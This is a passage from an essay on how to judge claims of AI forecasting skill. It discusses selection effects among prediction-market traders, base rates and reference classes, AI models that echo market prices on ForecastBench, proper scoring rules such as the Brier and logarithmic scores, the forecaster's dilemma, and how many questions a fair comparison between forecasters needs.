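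He proves that a betting score is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the market gives an event a 50% chance, and a bettor who thinks the chance is 70% puts 70% of his money on "yes" and 30% on "no". If the event happens, he has 0.70/0.50, or 1.4, times what he started with, which is also the likelihood ratio of a 70% forecast to a 50% one. If the bettor then divides all his money on the next bet according to his forecast, the scores multiply, as likelihood ratios do.

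The bettor has to declare each bet before the outcome and count all the money he risked. Trading on an exchange meets the first requirement, because nobody can backdate a trade. In this respect, a trading account is better evidence than a forecast in a blog post.

The second requirement gives a simple way to deal with hidden attempts. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 factors, staking $1 on each. She loses 19 times and wins $20 on the last. If she reports only the last test, her score appears to be 20, but she risked $20 altogether, so it is really 20/20, or 1, which is no evidence at all. (He adds that this is too harsh if the earlier tests were promising and merely inconclusive.)

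An evaluator can count Kalshi's traders as attempts, like the scientist's 20 tests. If a million people each staked $35 at fair prices, they would still have $35 million between them on average, so on average at most 17.5 of them could reach $2 million. If a million people each guessed ten coin flips, about 977 would get all ten right. Selection therefore weakens the Kalshi claim much less than it weakens a claim of ten correct calls.

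The true number of lucky accounts would probably be well below 17.5. A bettor can come close to Ville's limit only by repeatedly risking everything, for example by staking the whole account on 16 even-money bets in a row, which multiplies it by 65,536 with a probability of 1 in 65,536. Few people bet like that. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why the limit is also conservative over a fixed period, such as seven months. Assuming fair prices is generous too, given the losses reported in the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). If the average account shrinks, even fewer will reach $2 million by luck.

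It also matters whom the evaluator counts. Alexander was writing about AI forecasters, so a lucky gambler without an AI would not have appeared in his post. If 1,000 people (an invented figure) were using AI systems to bet on Kalshi, the chance that at least one of them would multiply their stake by 57,000 through luck alone would be less than 2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people were making very bold bets with AI systems.

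### What is still unknown about the Kalshi account

All of this assumes that the figures are right, and unreliable reporting limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose one in 1,000 founders without any forecasting skill would tell a story like this because of careless accounting, faulty memory or exaggeration. The story's likelihood ratio in favour of skill is then at most 1,000 to 1, even though the profit, if real, would be much stronger evidence. Several facts would make the claim easier to judge.

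Later deposits matter most. If Summer started with $35 and added $10,000 once the system seemed to work, he multiplied the money he risked by about 200, not 57,000. That would still be impressive, but luck could produce thousands of such accounts among a million traders. The starting point also matters. An account that opened with $1,000, fell to $35 and then rose to $2 million has grown 2,000-fold, and counting from its lowest point would be misleading. Earlier accounts that went bust matter less, because ten failed attempts at $35 each would reduce the factor only to about 5,200.

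A full statement from Kalshi would settle these points, because it would list every deposit, withdrawal and trade, and show whether the money came from thousands of small gains or a few enormous ones.

The number of traders is also uncertain. *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that, according to Kalshi, about three-quarters of its users have never deposited money, so a count of registered users would greatly overstate the number of attempts. The relevant number is smaller still, because it includes only people who bet aggressively enough to have a chance of reaching $2 million.

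Account records would allow a better test of luck than Ville's limit. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a study in which Gomez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a rival exchange whose transactions are public. For each account that had traded on at least ten events, they kept the events, prices and amounts the same but randomly switched which side the trader had taken, 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

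Only 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Another 29% made money without passing the test for skill, and these "lucky winners" took 69% of all gains. Some may have had skill that the test was too weak to detect, but a large profit is not enough to identify a skilled trader. Luck among a large number of accounts does not fully explain the skilled group. When the researchers divided the events at random and classified the accounts on one part, 44% of the skilled accounts also passed on the other, whereas about 5% would have passed by luck alone.

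Even if Summer's account passed this test, his AI might simply have reacted faster than other traders, without foreseeing anything they couldn't. Alexander suggests that AI systems profit partly by searching hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. Summer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for what was left. Speed is valuable on Kalshi. One professional there places 60 trades a minute and adjusts his offers 30 times a second, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Mehta, Long and Ostroff (2026).

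Evidence from Polymarket suggests that traders can profit without their trades revealing much about the future. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates profits from betting on whether an event will happen from profits from betting on when it will. Of the 13,241 accounts that had timing profits in at least five sets of markets, 7.8% had results significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce about 5%, and the paper estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% had real skill at timing. Almost none had real skill at predicting whether events would happen. The successful timers made a lot of money, but their trades didn't improve on the current price in predicting whether an event would happen within days. Gomez-Cram and colleagues, however, found that the trades of their skilled winners did predict both later prices and final outcomes, so how much foresight the best traders have remains unsettled.

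Traders can also make money without forecasting skill by using inside information. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $410,000 from 13 trades on Polymarket. Nothing suggests that Summer did this, but Nechepurenko points out that the test of random switching can't distinguish a trader with inside information from one who is good at spotting bad prices.

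With the account records, an evaluator could at least check whether the profit came mainly from speed or from foresight. They could recalculate the profit on each trade as if Summer had bought an hour later, at the price then, and again as if Summer had bought a day later. If most of the profit disappears after an hour, the AI was mainly quick to spot mistakes that others soon corrected. If most of it survives a day's delay, the AI probably had information about the events that other traders were slow to get.

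## Compare the success with the base rate and with simple rivals

A forecasting record can be complete, dated and free of hidden attempts and still show no skill, because the events may have been easy to predict. For example, from March to May 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sets out the results in a two-by-two table.

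| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

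The percentage of correct forecasts is misleading because tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of cases, so nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado. The threat score, which Gilbert proposed under another name, leaves these out. It divides the hits by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, so a perfect score is 1. Finley's score is 28/(28 + 72 + 23), or 0.23.

A low threat score doesn't show that Finley was guessing, because rare events are hard to predict. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a measure that deals with this. It takes the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracts the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm:

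28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

Always making the same forecast scores 0, and random guessing scores 0 on average, so Finley had real skill. Dividing the two shares instead of subtracting them gives a likelihood ratio of about 21 to 1 for his warnings. The chance of a tornado was 28% when Finley issued a warning, compared with 1.8% overall.

Whether Finley's forecasts were better than no warnings depends on how bad a missed tornado is compared with a false alarm. He made 95 errors and the "no tornado" rule would have made 51, but he gave warning of 28 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. His forecasts were better than no warnings if missing a tornado is more than about 2.6 times (72/28) as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than about 117 times as bad (2,680/23), expecting a tornado every day would have been better still.

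### Why most alarms about rare behaviour are wrong

The same problem arises with rare human behaviour. In an invented example, 1% of a company's 10,000 employees will resign next month. A model flags 90% of those who will resign and wrongly flags 5% of those who won't. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 who resign and 495 of the 9,900 who stay. Only 90 of the 585 employees it flags, or about 15%, resign.

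An alarm from this model is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. But the odds of resignation start at 1 to 99, so an alarm raises them only to 18 to 99. If 10% of employees were going to resign, two-thirds of the same model's alarms would be correct. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's alarms will be as reliable among their own customers or staff as they were in the seller's test.

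The model's predictions are also correct for 95% of employees overall, but predicting that nobody will resign would be correct for 99%. Someone promoting the model could still truthfully describe 90 resignations that it predicted.

### The Target pregnancy story

In probably the best-known story of this kind, the American retailer Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant, before her father knew. The story began with a 2010 conference talk in which Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, described a project to predict which customers were pregnant. Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* reprints an account by Eric Siegel, who ran the conference and later introduced Pole to the reporter Charles Duhigg.

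Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (The New York Times, 2012) explains that Pole's model used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to give each shopper a pregnancy score. About a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis and complained that his daughter, still in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later, the father apologised, because he had since learned that she was due in August. Forbes then reported the story under a headline stating as fact that Target had figured out the pregnancy.

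The anecdote comes from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but refused to identify them. Even if the conversation happened as described, the article doesn't show that the daughter was on Pole's list, or what score the model gave her. The 87% chance of pregnancy mentioned in the article is for a shopper from Atlanta whom a Target employee made up as an illustration. AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* now places the real family in Atlanta too.

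Siegel thinks the model probably had nothing to do with it. One reason is that Target disguised its baby offers by mixing them with unrelated ones, so the father shouldn't have noticed anything odd. This reason holds only if Target was already mixing the offers when the daughter's coupons arrived, and it may not have been. According to The New York Times, Target began doing so after learning that some women reacted badly.

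A bigger problem is that the story fills only one cell of the two-by-two table. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst interviewed in *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), points out that nobody heard about the women who got the coupons and weren't pregnant. Harford adds that Target may have sent such offers to everyone on its mailing list. Pole's own list contained tens of thousands of women. Suppose it had 30,000 and only 15% were pregnant (both figures are invented). Target would still have sent coupons to 4,500 pregnant women, and it would not be very surprising if one was a teenager who hadn't told her father.

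To judge the model, an evaluator would need to know how many women on the list were pregnant and how many pregnant customers were missing from it. They would also want to know how well a simple rule would have done, such as sending coupons to every woman who bought prenatal vitamins. The model may well have been profitable, because coupons are cheap and even a list that is 15% right could be much better than a random one. But the story about the teenager could equally have happened with a good model, a bad one or none.

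### How to choose a reference class

A base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, a set statisticians call the reference class. The cases should resemble the event in ways that affect the outcome, and there should be enough of them to give a stable rate, but closer matching leaves fewer cases. A sensible approach is to start with a broad class and narrow it only where there is a clear reason to think a feature matters, stopping before just a handful of cases remain. The class should also be defined using only facts known when the forecast was made.

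Often several reference classes are defensible and give different base rates. For example, on 18 June 2026 the English constituency of Makerfield held a by-election, a vote to fill a vacant seat in Parliament. The main candidates were Andy Burnham, the popular mayor of Greater Manchester, for the governing Labour Party, and Robert Kenyon for Reform UK, a right-wing party that was leading the national polls.

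Labour beat Reform in Makerfield by about 13 points at the 2024 general election, judging by the vote changes in UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026). Since then, national polls had shown a 14-point swing from Labour to Reform, according to Swingometer's *By-election update* (2026). The same swing in Makerfield would move the gap between the parties by 28 points, giving Reform a win of about 15. The local elections in May looked even worse for Labour, since Reform won every ward in the constituency. But all five published polls of Makerfield had Burnham ahead, by seven points on average.

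*Labour has no right to win Makerfield* (Walker, 2026) shows how much a forecast depends on the factors included. Walker's model predicted a 14-point Reform win when it used demographics, local results and national polls. When he added Burnham's personal appeal, tactical voting and the effect of Restore Britain, a new party to the right of Reform, it predicted a Labour win of more than five points.

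After the event, people can choose whichever reference class suits them. If an AI system had named Burnham as the winner, its owner could cite the national swing to call the prediction brilliant, while a sceptic could cite the constituency polls to call it obvious.

When this happens, the evaluator should calculate the base rate for every defensible class, report the range, and say which of these rates the system beats. To show unusual foresight, the system should also have to beat the most informative evidence that was public at the time, since anyone could have used it. In Makerfield that was probably the constituency polls, although such polls have a mixed record. Swingometer looked at three other recent by-elections that had them, and in each one the polls missed at least one party's vote share by at least five points.

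### Which rivals to use

An evaluator can usually find four kinds of rival, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. Publicity for an AI system is most likely to leave out the evidence from polls and markets, because that evidence is usually what makes a correct prediction look ordinary.

| Rival | What it forecasts | Its forecast for Makerfield |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The same result as last time | Labour |
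| The base rate | The usual result in comparable cases | Reform, going by the national swing or the local elections |
| The favourite in polls or markets | Whoever leads the polls or has the highest price | Labour, with a 94% chance on Polymarket |
| A human crowd | The combined probability from many forecasters | Labour, with an 88.3% chance on Metaculus |

The market and crowd figures come from Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026). Metaculus is a site where people make forecasts without betting money. The order of the rivals is only a rough guide, because in Makerfield "no change" was right and the more sophisticated calculation from the national swing was wrong.

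The rival's forecast should date from the same time as the system's. Polymarket gave Burnham a 72% chance on the Sunday before the vote and 94% by 2pm on Thursday, polling day. A system that gave him a 100% chance on Sunday would have beaten the market by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.72, or 1.4 to 1. By Thursday afternoon, the largest possible ratio was 1.06 to 1.

Comparing forecasts from the same date sometimes helps the AI. A language model that cannot search the web has no news from after its training cutoff, while a market's final price reflects what traders have learned since. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price at that model's cutoff.

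Differences between rivals can be very small. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a sports example in which a model that used home advantage and each team's record beat one that used home advantage alone by 0.8 percentage points, and a prediction market did better by another 0.4. An evaluator would need very many games to detect gaps like these, and a system that beats the simplest model could easily lose to the market.

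### When the system can copy the crowd

Anyone can match a crowd of good forecasters by repeating the crowd's forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a language model's training text may include human forecasts, or that the model may find them by searching. A claim that it "matches human performance" could then be circular.

This has happened on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with people. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and many entrants see the market price along with the question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger examined the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model on these questions in October 2025. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its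 prompts, and 26 of the 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

The obvious rival here is someone who copies the price and submits it as their forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) scored this strategy on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The copier would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. The institute's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Almost all their apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

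Dominus also tested 527 entrants against the price, and 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), who had seen the prices too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* may well be right about parity, but AI models and superforecasters can be equally good without either being much better than the market.

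The score for copying the price depends on the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a different selection of ForecastBench questions, on which copying scores about 81.5. A system's score of 75 therefore means little unless the evaluator knows what copying would have scored on the same questions.

Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. The useful evidence then comes from the questions where the two disagree. If an AI repeats the crowd's forecast on 90 questions out of 100, those 90 are no evidence of its own ability, however accurate they are. The evaluator should check whether the AI's changes on the other ten moved the forecasts closer to what happened, though ten questions would be too few to settle much.

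A system can also be less accurate than the market and still be useful. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) argues that a model's value depends on whether its disagreements with another forecast systematically correct that forecast's errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that in heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the AI, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. This would be hard to explain if the AI had only been making a poor copy of the price.

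### Six models and the Makerfield by-election

Makerfield was also the subject of an experiment with AI voters by James Ransom of University College London and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford. They used census data to create 42,265 imaginary voters, each with an age, sex, ethnicity and level of household deprivation. They then asked AI models to vote as each one. Every model received the same briefing and a list of the 14 candidates, in an order that changed each time.

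The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) reports results for six models. Four ran on the full electorate, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, only on a 1% sample because of cost. Four of the six models predicted a Reform win. Burnham won with 54.8% of the vote to Reform's 34.5%, a majority of 9,231.

Ransom and Whittle published the results of the four full runs after the polls closed and before anyone knew the outcome, so there is little doubt about what those models predicted. The three simpler forecasts that pointed to Labour (no change, the polls and the markets) all beat the models that predicted a Reform win. The large number of imaginary voters didn't help, for the same reason that extra AI characters didn't fix Aaru's forecasts in 2024.

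OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did very well. It gave Burnham 60.7% and put him about 9,000 votes ahead, very close to his real majority. The constituency polls were much further off, showing an average lead of seven points when the true lead was 20. If GPT-5.4-mini had been the only model tested, or the only one anybody wrote about, its forecast could have become a famous AI prediction.

But the six models' forecasts for Reform ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%, so there was a good chance that one would land near the truth. Even if all six had picked between Labour and Reform by flipping a coin, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one named the winner. Reskilled, the blog where the researchers posted their results, also warns that enough simulations will eventually produce an "eerily accurate forecast". Before the count, nobody had a good reason to trust GPT-5.4-mini over the others.

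Six models given the same voters and the same briefing produced Reform vote shares up to 42 points apart, so at least one had to be wrong by 21 points or more, whatever the result. That spread is solid evidence that the prediction depends on the model used. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to justify their choice of model, and one by-election isn't enough to justify it.

One race is also too little evidence to conclude that the method usually fails. Coin flips could easily get four out of six calls wrong, and the models probably shared some of their mistakes, so their calls aren't six independent tests. Makerfield was an unusual contest too, with a candidate far more popular than his party.

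We also cannot tell from the result whether the models or the briefing were at fault. The briefing summarised national polls and recent local elections. Walker's model used much the same information and predicted a 14-point Reform win when he left Burnham out. Ransom and Whittle say that most of the models missed Burnham's personal standing and the tactical votes for him. They offered this explanation after the result, but Walker and Swingometer had both described a Burnham effect before the vote, so it is more than hindsight. The researchers could test the explanation by running the same models again with the constituency polls in the briefing. If the models then predicted a Burnham win, however, they might only be copying the polls, so the researchers would have to compare the models' predictions with the polls themselves over many by-elections.

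## Score the whole record with a proper scoring rule

To compare an AI system with the polls over many by-elections, an evaluator has to score each forecast and average the scores. A scoring rule bases each score on the stated probability and what happened, whereas counting correct calls ignores the probabilities. The average should include every forecast the system made.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

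The Brier score of a forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau. He worried that forecasters were "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. His example was ten real forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times. They scored 0.095 on average, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his published figures are twice these.)

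The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. For example, when an event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.357 and a 50% forecast scores 0.693. The difference is 0.336, which is ln(1.4).

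Helmut Norpoth's probabilities for the last three presidential elections show how the scores work.

| Election | Chance he gave the eventual winner | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 87% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2020 | 9% | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| 2024 | 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| Always saying 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

He did worse than a coin flip on both scores, and the likelihood ratio is about 6.4 to 1 in favour of the coin. Three elections are far too few to settle how good his model is, and his poor scores come mostly from 2020. But the scores penalise him for being confident when he was wrong, which a tally of one correct call out of three does not.

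The two scores differ most at the extremes. The Illinois model that gave Trump a 0% chance in 2016 has a Brier score of 1 for that forecast and an infinite logarithmic score, which no number of later successes could make finite. An infinite penalty may be too harsh if the graders sometimes record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% in one set of automatically graded questions. They also show, in a simple model, that a forecaster facing such errors can improve her logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, she should stay between about 4% and 96%.

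### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, because it depends only on q. The first term is zero if she states p = q and positive otherwise, so any other answer makes her expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if only the honest answer gives the best expected score, as it does here. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

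Plain accuracy is not a proper scoring rule, because it doesn't penalise exaggeration. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 51% chance, she can say 51%, 75% or 99%, and each will count as a "yes" that is right 51% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, does separate these answers, with an expected score of 0.25 for saying 51% and 0.48 for saying 99%. Paleka and colleagues, who cite a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage on this point, would use accuracy only as a sanity check.

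Some reasonable-looking rules, such as the average unsquared gap between probability and outcome, are worse than accuracy because they reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she reports 100%, her expected gap falls to 0.30, which is a better score. An evaluator who ranked systems this way would favour those that only ever state 0% or 100%.

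The proof also assumes that the forecaster must answer every question. If she can skip questions, she can improve her average by avoiding the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculate in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone whose average Brier score is 0.16 should skip every event whose probability q is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows q exactly. Her expected score on such an event is q(1 − q), which is higher, and therefore worse, than 0.16.

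Metaculus discourages skipping questions in its bot tournaments by ranking bots on their total score relative to other entrants, not their average. One entrant in 2025 still withheld his bot's forecasts whenever it gave "yes" a probability above 50%, because such forecasts had done badly before. He later regretted this because bots that answered those questions correctly overtook his. An evaluator comparing two systems should use only the questions that both answered, and find out why each skipped the others.

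### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, split the average Brier score into three parts. To calculate them, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ forecasts with probability pₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. If N is the total number of forecasts and o is the share of all the events that happened, the average Brier score is

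Σnₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²/N − Σnₖ(oₖ − o)²/N + o(1 − o)

The first part is the calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The third part, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

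Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² | nₖ(oₖ − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Dividing the totals by 100 gives a calibration error of 0.008 and a resolution of 0.072. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25, or 0.186.

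The forecaster was somewhat overconfident, but this barely worsened her score. If she had said 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90%, she would have scored 0.178, which is 0.008 better. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this comparison to explain the parts of the score. The 0.008 is the calibration error. The resolution is 0.072, the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat the base rate's score of 0.25.

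An evaluator should usually care more about resolution than calibration. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle fix poor calibration but can't add resolution. If a system assigns 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, its user can read 90% as 80%. But if it assigns 50% to every event, correcting that number can't show which events are more likely.

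Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave. Suppose there are 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and a forecaster gives each a 1% chance. One of her 100 forecasts comes true, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts add no information beyond the number of cardinals. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true and none of her 0.5% forecasts do.

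The Brier score still ranks the second forecaster higher, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, because her resolution outweighs her calibration error. She also gave the winner ten times the probability that the first forecaster did. Her calibration was bound to be poor over a single conclave, because at most one of the five front-runners could win, so the share of her 10% forecasts that came true had to be 0% or 20%.

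A company that advertises its system as "well calibrated" has therefore said little about the system's skill. The evaluator should also ask for the system's resolution, or for the full table of forecasts and outcomes, from which anyone can calculate both calibration and resolution.

### Averages that mix different kinds of question

A Brier score means little unless you know how often the events happened. If they happened 5% of the time, a forecaster who always said 5% would score 0.0475, which beats a seemingly excellent 0.05. In the Metaculus bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so a bot that always gave "yes" a 20% chance would have scored 0.16 on them.

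Averaging scores for rare events and near coin flips together can also hide skill at predicting the rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly and says 50% for everything else, which gives her an average score of 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events and says 5% each time, but scores 0.15 on the coin flips instead of 0.25. His average is about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better than hers, even though she predicted every rare event.

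This happens because a forecaster can gain at most 0.0475 over the base rate on each rare question, but up to 0.25 on each coin flip. The logarithmic score narrows the difference. If the second forecaster is calibrated and always says either 18% or 82% on the coin flips, he gains about 0.22 on each, while the first forecaster gains about 0.20 on each rare question.

Reporting the groups separately is clearer than choosing between the scores. Skill compared with the base rate is 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B₀ is the score for always stating the base rate. The first forecaster has 100% skill on rare events and none on coin flips. The second has none on rare events and 40% on coin flips. A buyer who wants warnings of rare events can then see which one to hire. (Gneiting and Raftery note that skill calculated this way is not strictly a proper score, though Murphy showed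 that the benefit of dishonesty becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.)

### The forecaster's dilemma

When forecasts are judged only after something extreme has happened, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples of this kind of judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, a few economists became famous for having predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though Italy's Supreme Court later cleared them.

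A proper scoring rule stops being proper once the evaluator selects forecasts by their outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states a probability of p. If the evaluator scores the forecast only when the event happens, the term for the event not happening drops out, and her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)². She then does best by saying 100%, however unlikely she thinks the event is.

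In an invented example, two AI systems estimate the chance of a riot in a city each week for 200 weeks, and riots occur in ten of those weeks. The alarmist system gives 90% every week. The careful system gives 30% in 20 of the weeks, six of which have riots, and 2% in the other 180, four of which have riots.

| | Brier score in the ten riot weeks | Brier score in all 200 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist system | 0.01 | 0.77 |
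| Careful system | 0.68 | 0.041 |
| Always saying 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |

Anyone who checked the forecasts only after riots would find that the alarmist had given a 90% chance every time, while the careful system had never gone above 30%. Over the whole record, however, the alarmist scored three times as badly as a coin flip, and the careful system scored slightly better than always forecasting the base rate.

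Each riot is evidence for the alarmist, by a likelihood ratio of at least 0.90/0.30, or 3 to 1. But each quiet week is evidence against it, by at least 0.70/0.10, or 7 to 1, and there were 190 quiet weeks. People who hear about the systems only after a riot get only the evidence for the alarmist. This is the main formal reason to distrust praise that follows a striking event, even if every forecast was public, dated and accurately reported.

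Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster predicted the expected value of each outcome. Another, the "extremist", always predicted that value plus 2.5, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67), but among the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

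The dilemma also makes good forecasters look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast of demand was too low. On days picked because demand was unusually high, even a calibrated forecast will tend to look too low. A forecaster who knows that people will check only those days has a reason to exaggerate demand, because nobody will notice when the forecast is too high.

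Language models may be especially likely to benefit. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in cities simulated by an open-source version of the game SimCity. They replayed each city 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probability of each event. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. All 24 would have scored better on these questions by forecasting 5% every time.

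Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked events whose true probability was low, and the models didn't have that information. Even a calibrated forecaster with limited information would tend to overestimate the probability of such events. Still, the more capable models overestimated it less, so someone who looked only at the disasters that happened would tend to prefer the weaker models.

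The dilemma matters less when events are highly predictable. If the careful system had given a 95% chance in every riot week, it would have beaten the alarmist in those weeks too. Few kinds of human behaviour are that predictable, so an evaluator should assume the dilemma applies unless there is evidence otherwise.

An evaluator can fix this by selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues show is safe. In the invented example, that means looking at every week in which a system gave a high probability. The alarmist's 90% forecasts came true 5% of the time, while the careful system's 30% forecasts came true 30% of the time. A journalist told that an AI predicted a crash can do roughly the same by asking for every date on which it predicted one.

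### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with the whole record, one system may score better than another by luck. If both answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one Brier score from the other on each question and average the differences. This reduces the noise in the comparison, because the same questions are usually hard for both systems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing language models. If two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference.

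Suppose the true average difference is d and the differences have a standard deviation of s. To have an 80% chance of detecting d (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² = 7.84 × (s/d)²

independent questions. If s is 0.10 and d is 0.01, that is about 780.

A difference of 0.01 in Brier score can represent a large difference in ability. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that when two forecasters give probabilities p and b for an event with true probability q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². If q is 50% and one forecaster states it exactly while the other is ten points off, the difference has an expected value of 0.10², or 0.01, and a standard deviation of 0.10. It therefore takes about 780 questions to show reliably that a perfect forecaster is better than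 one who is ten points off every time.

| How far off the rival is | True difference in Brier score | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3,140 |
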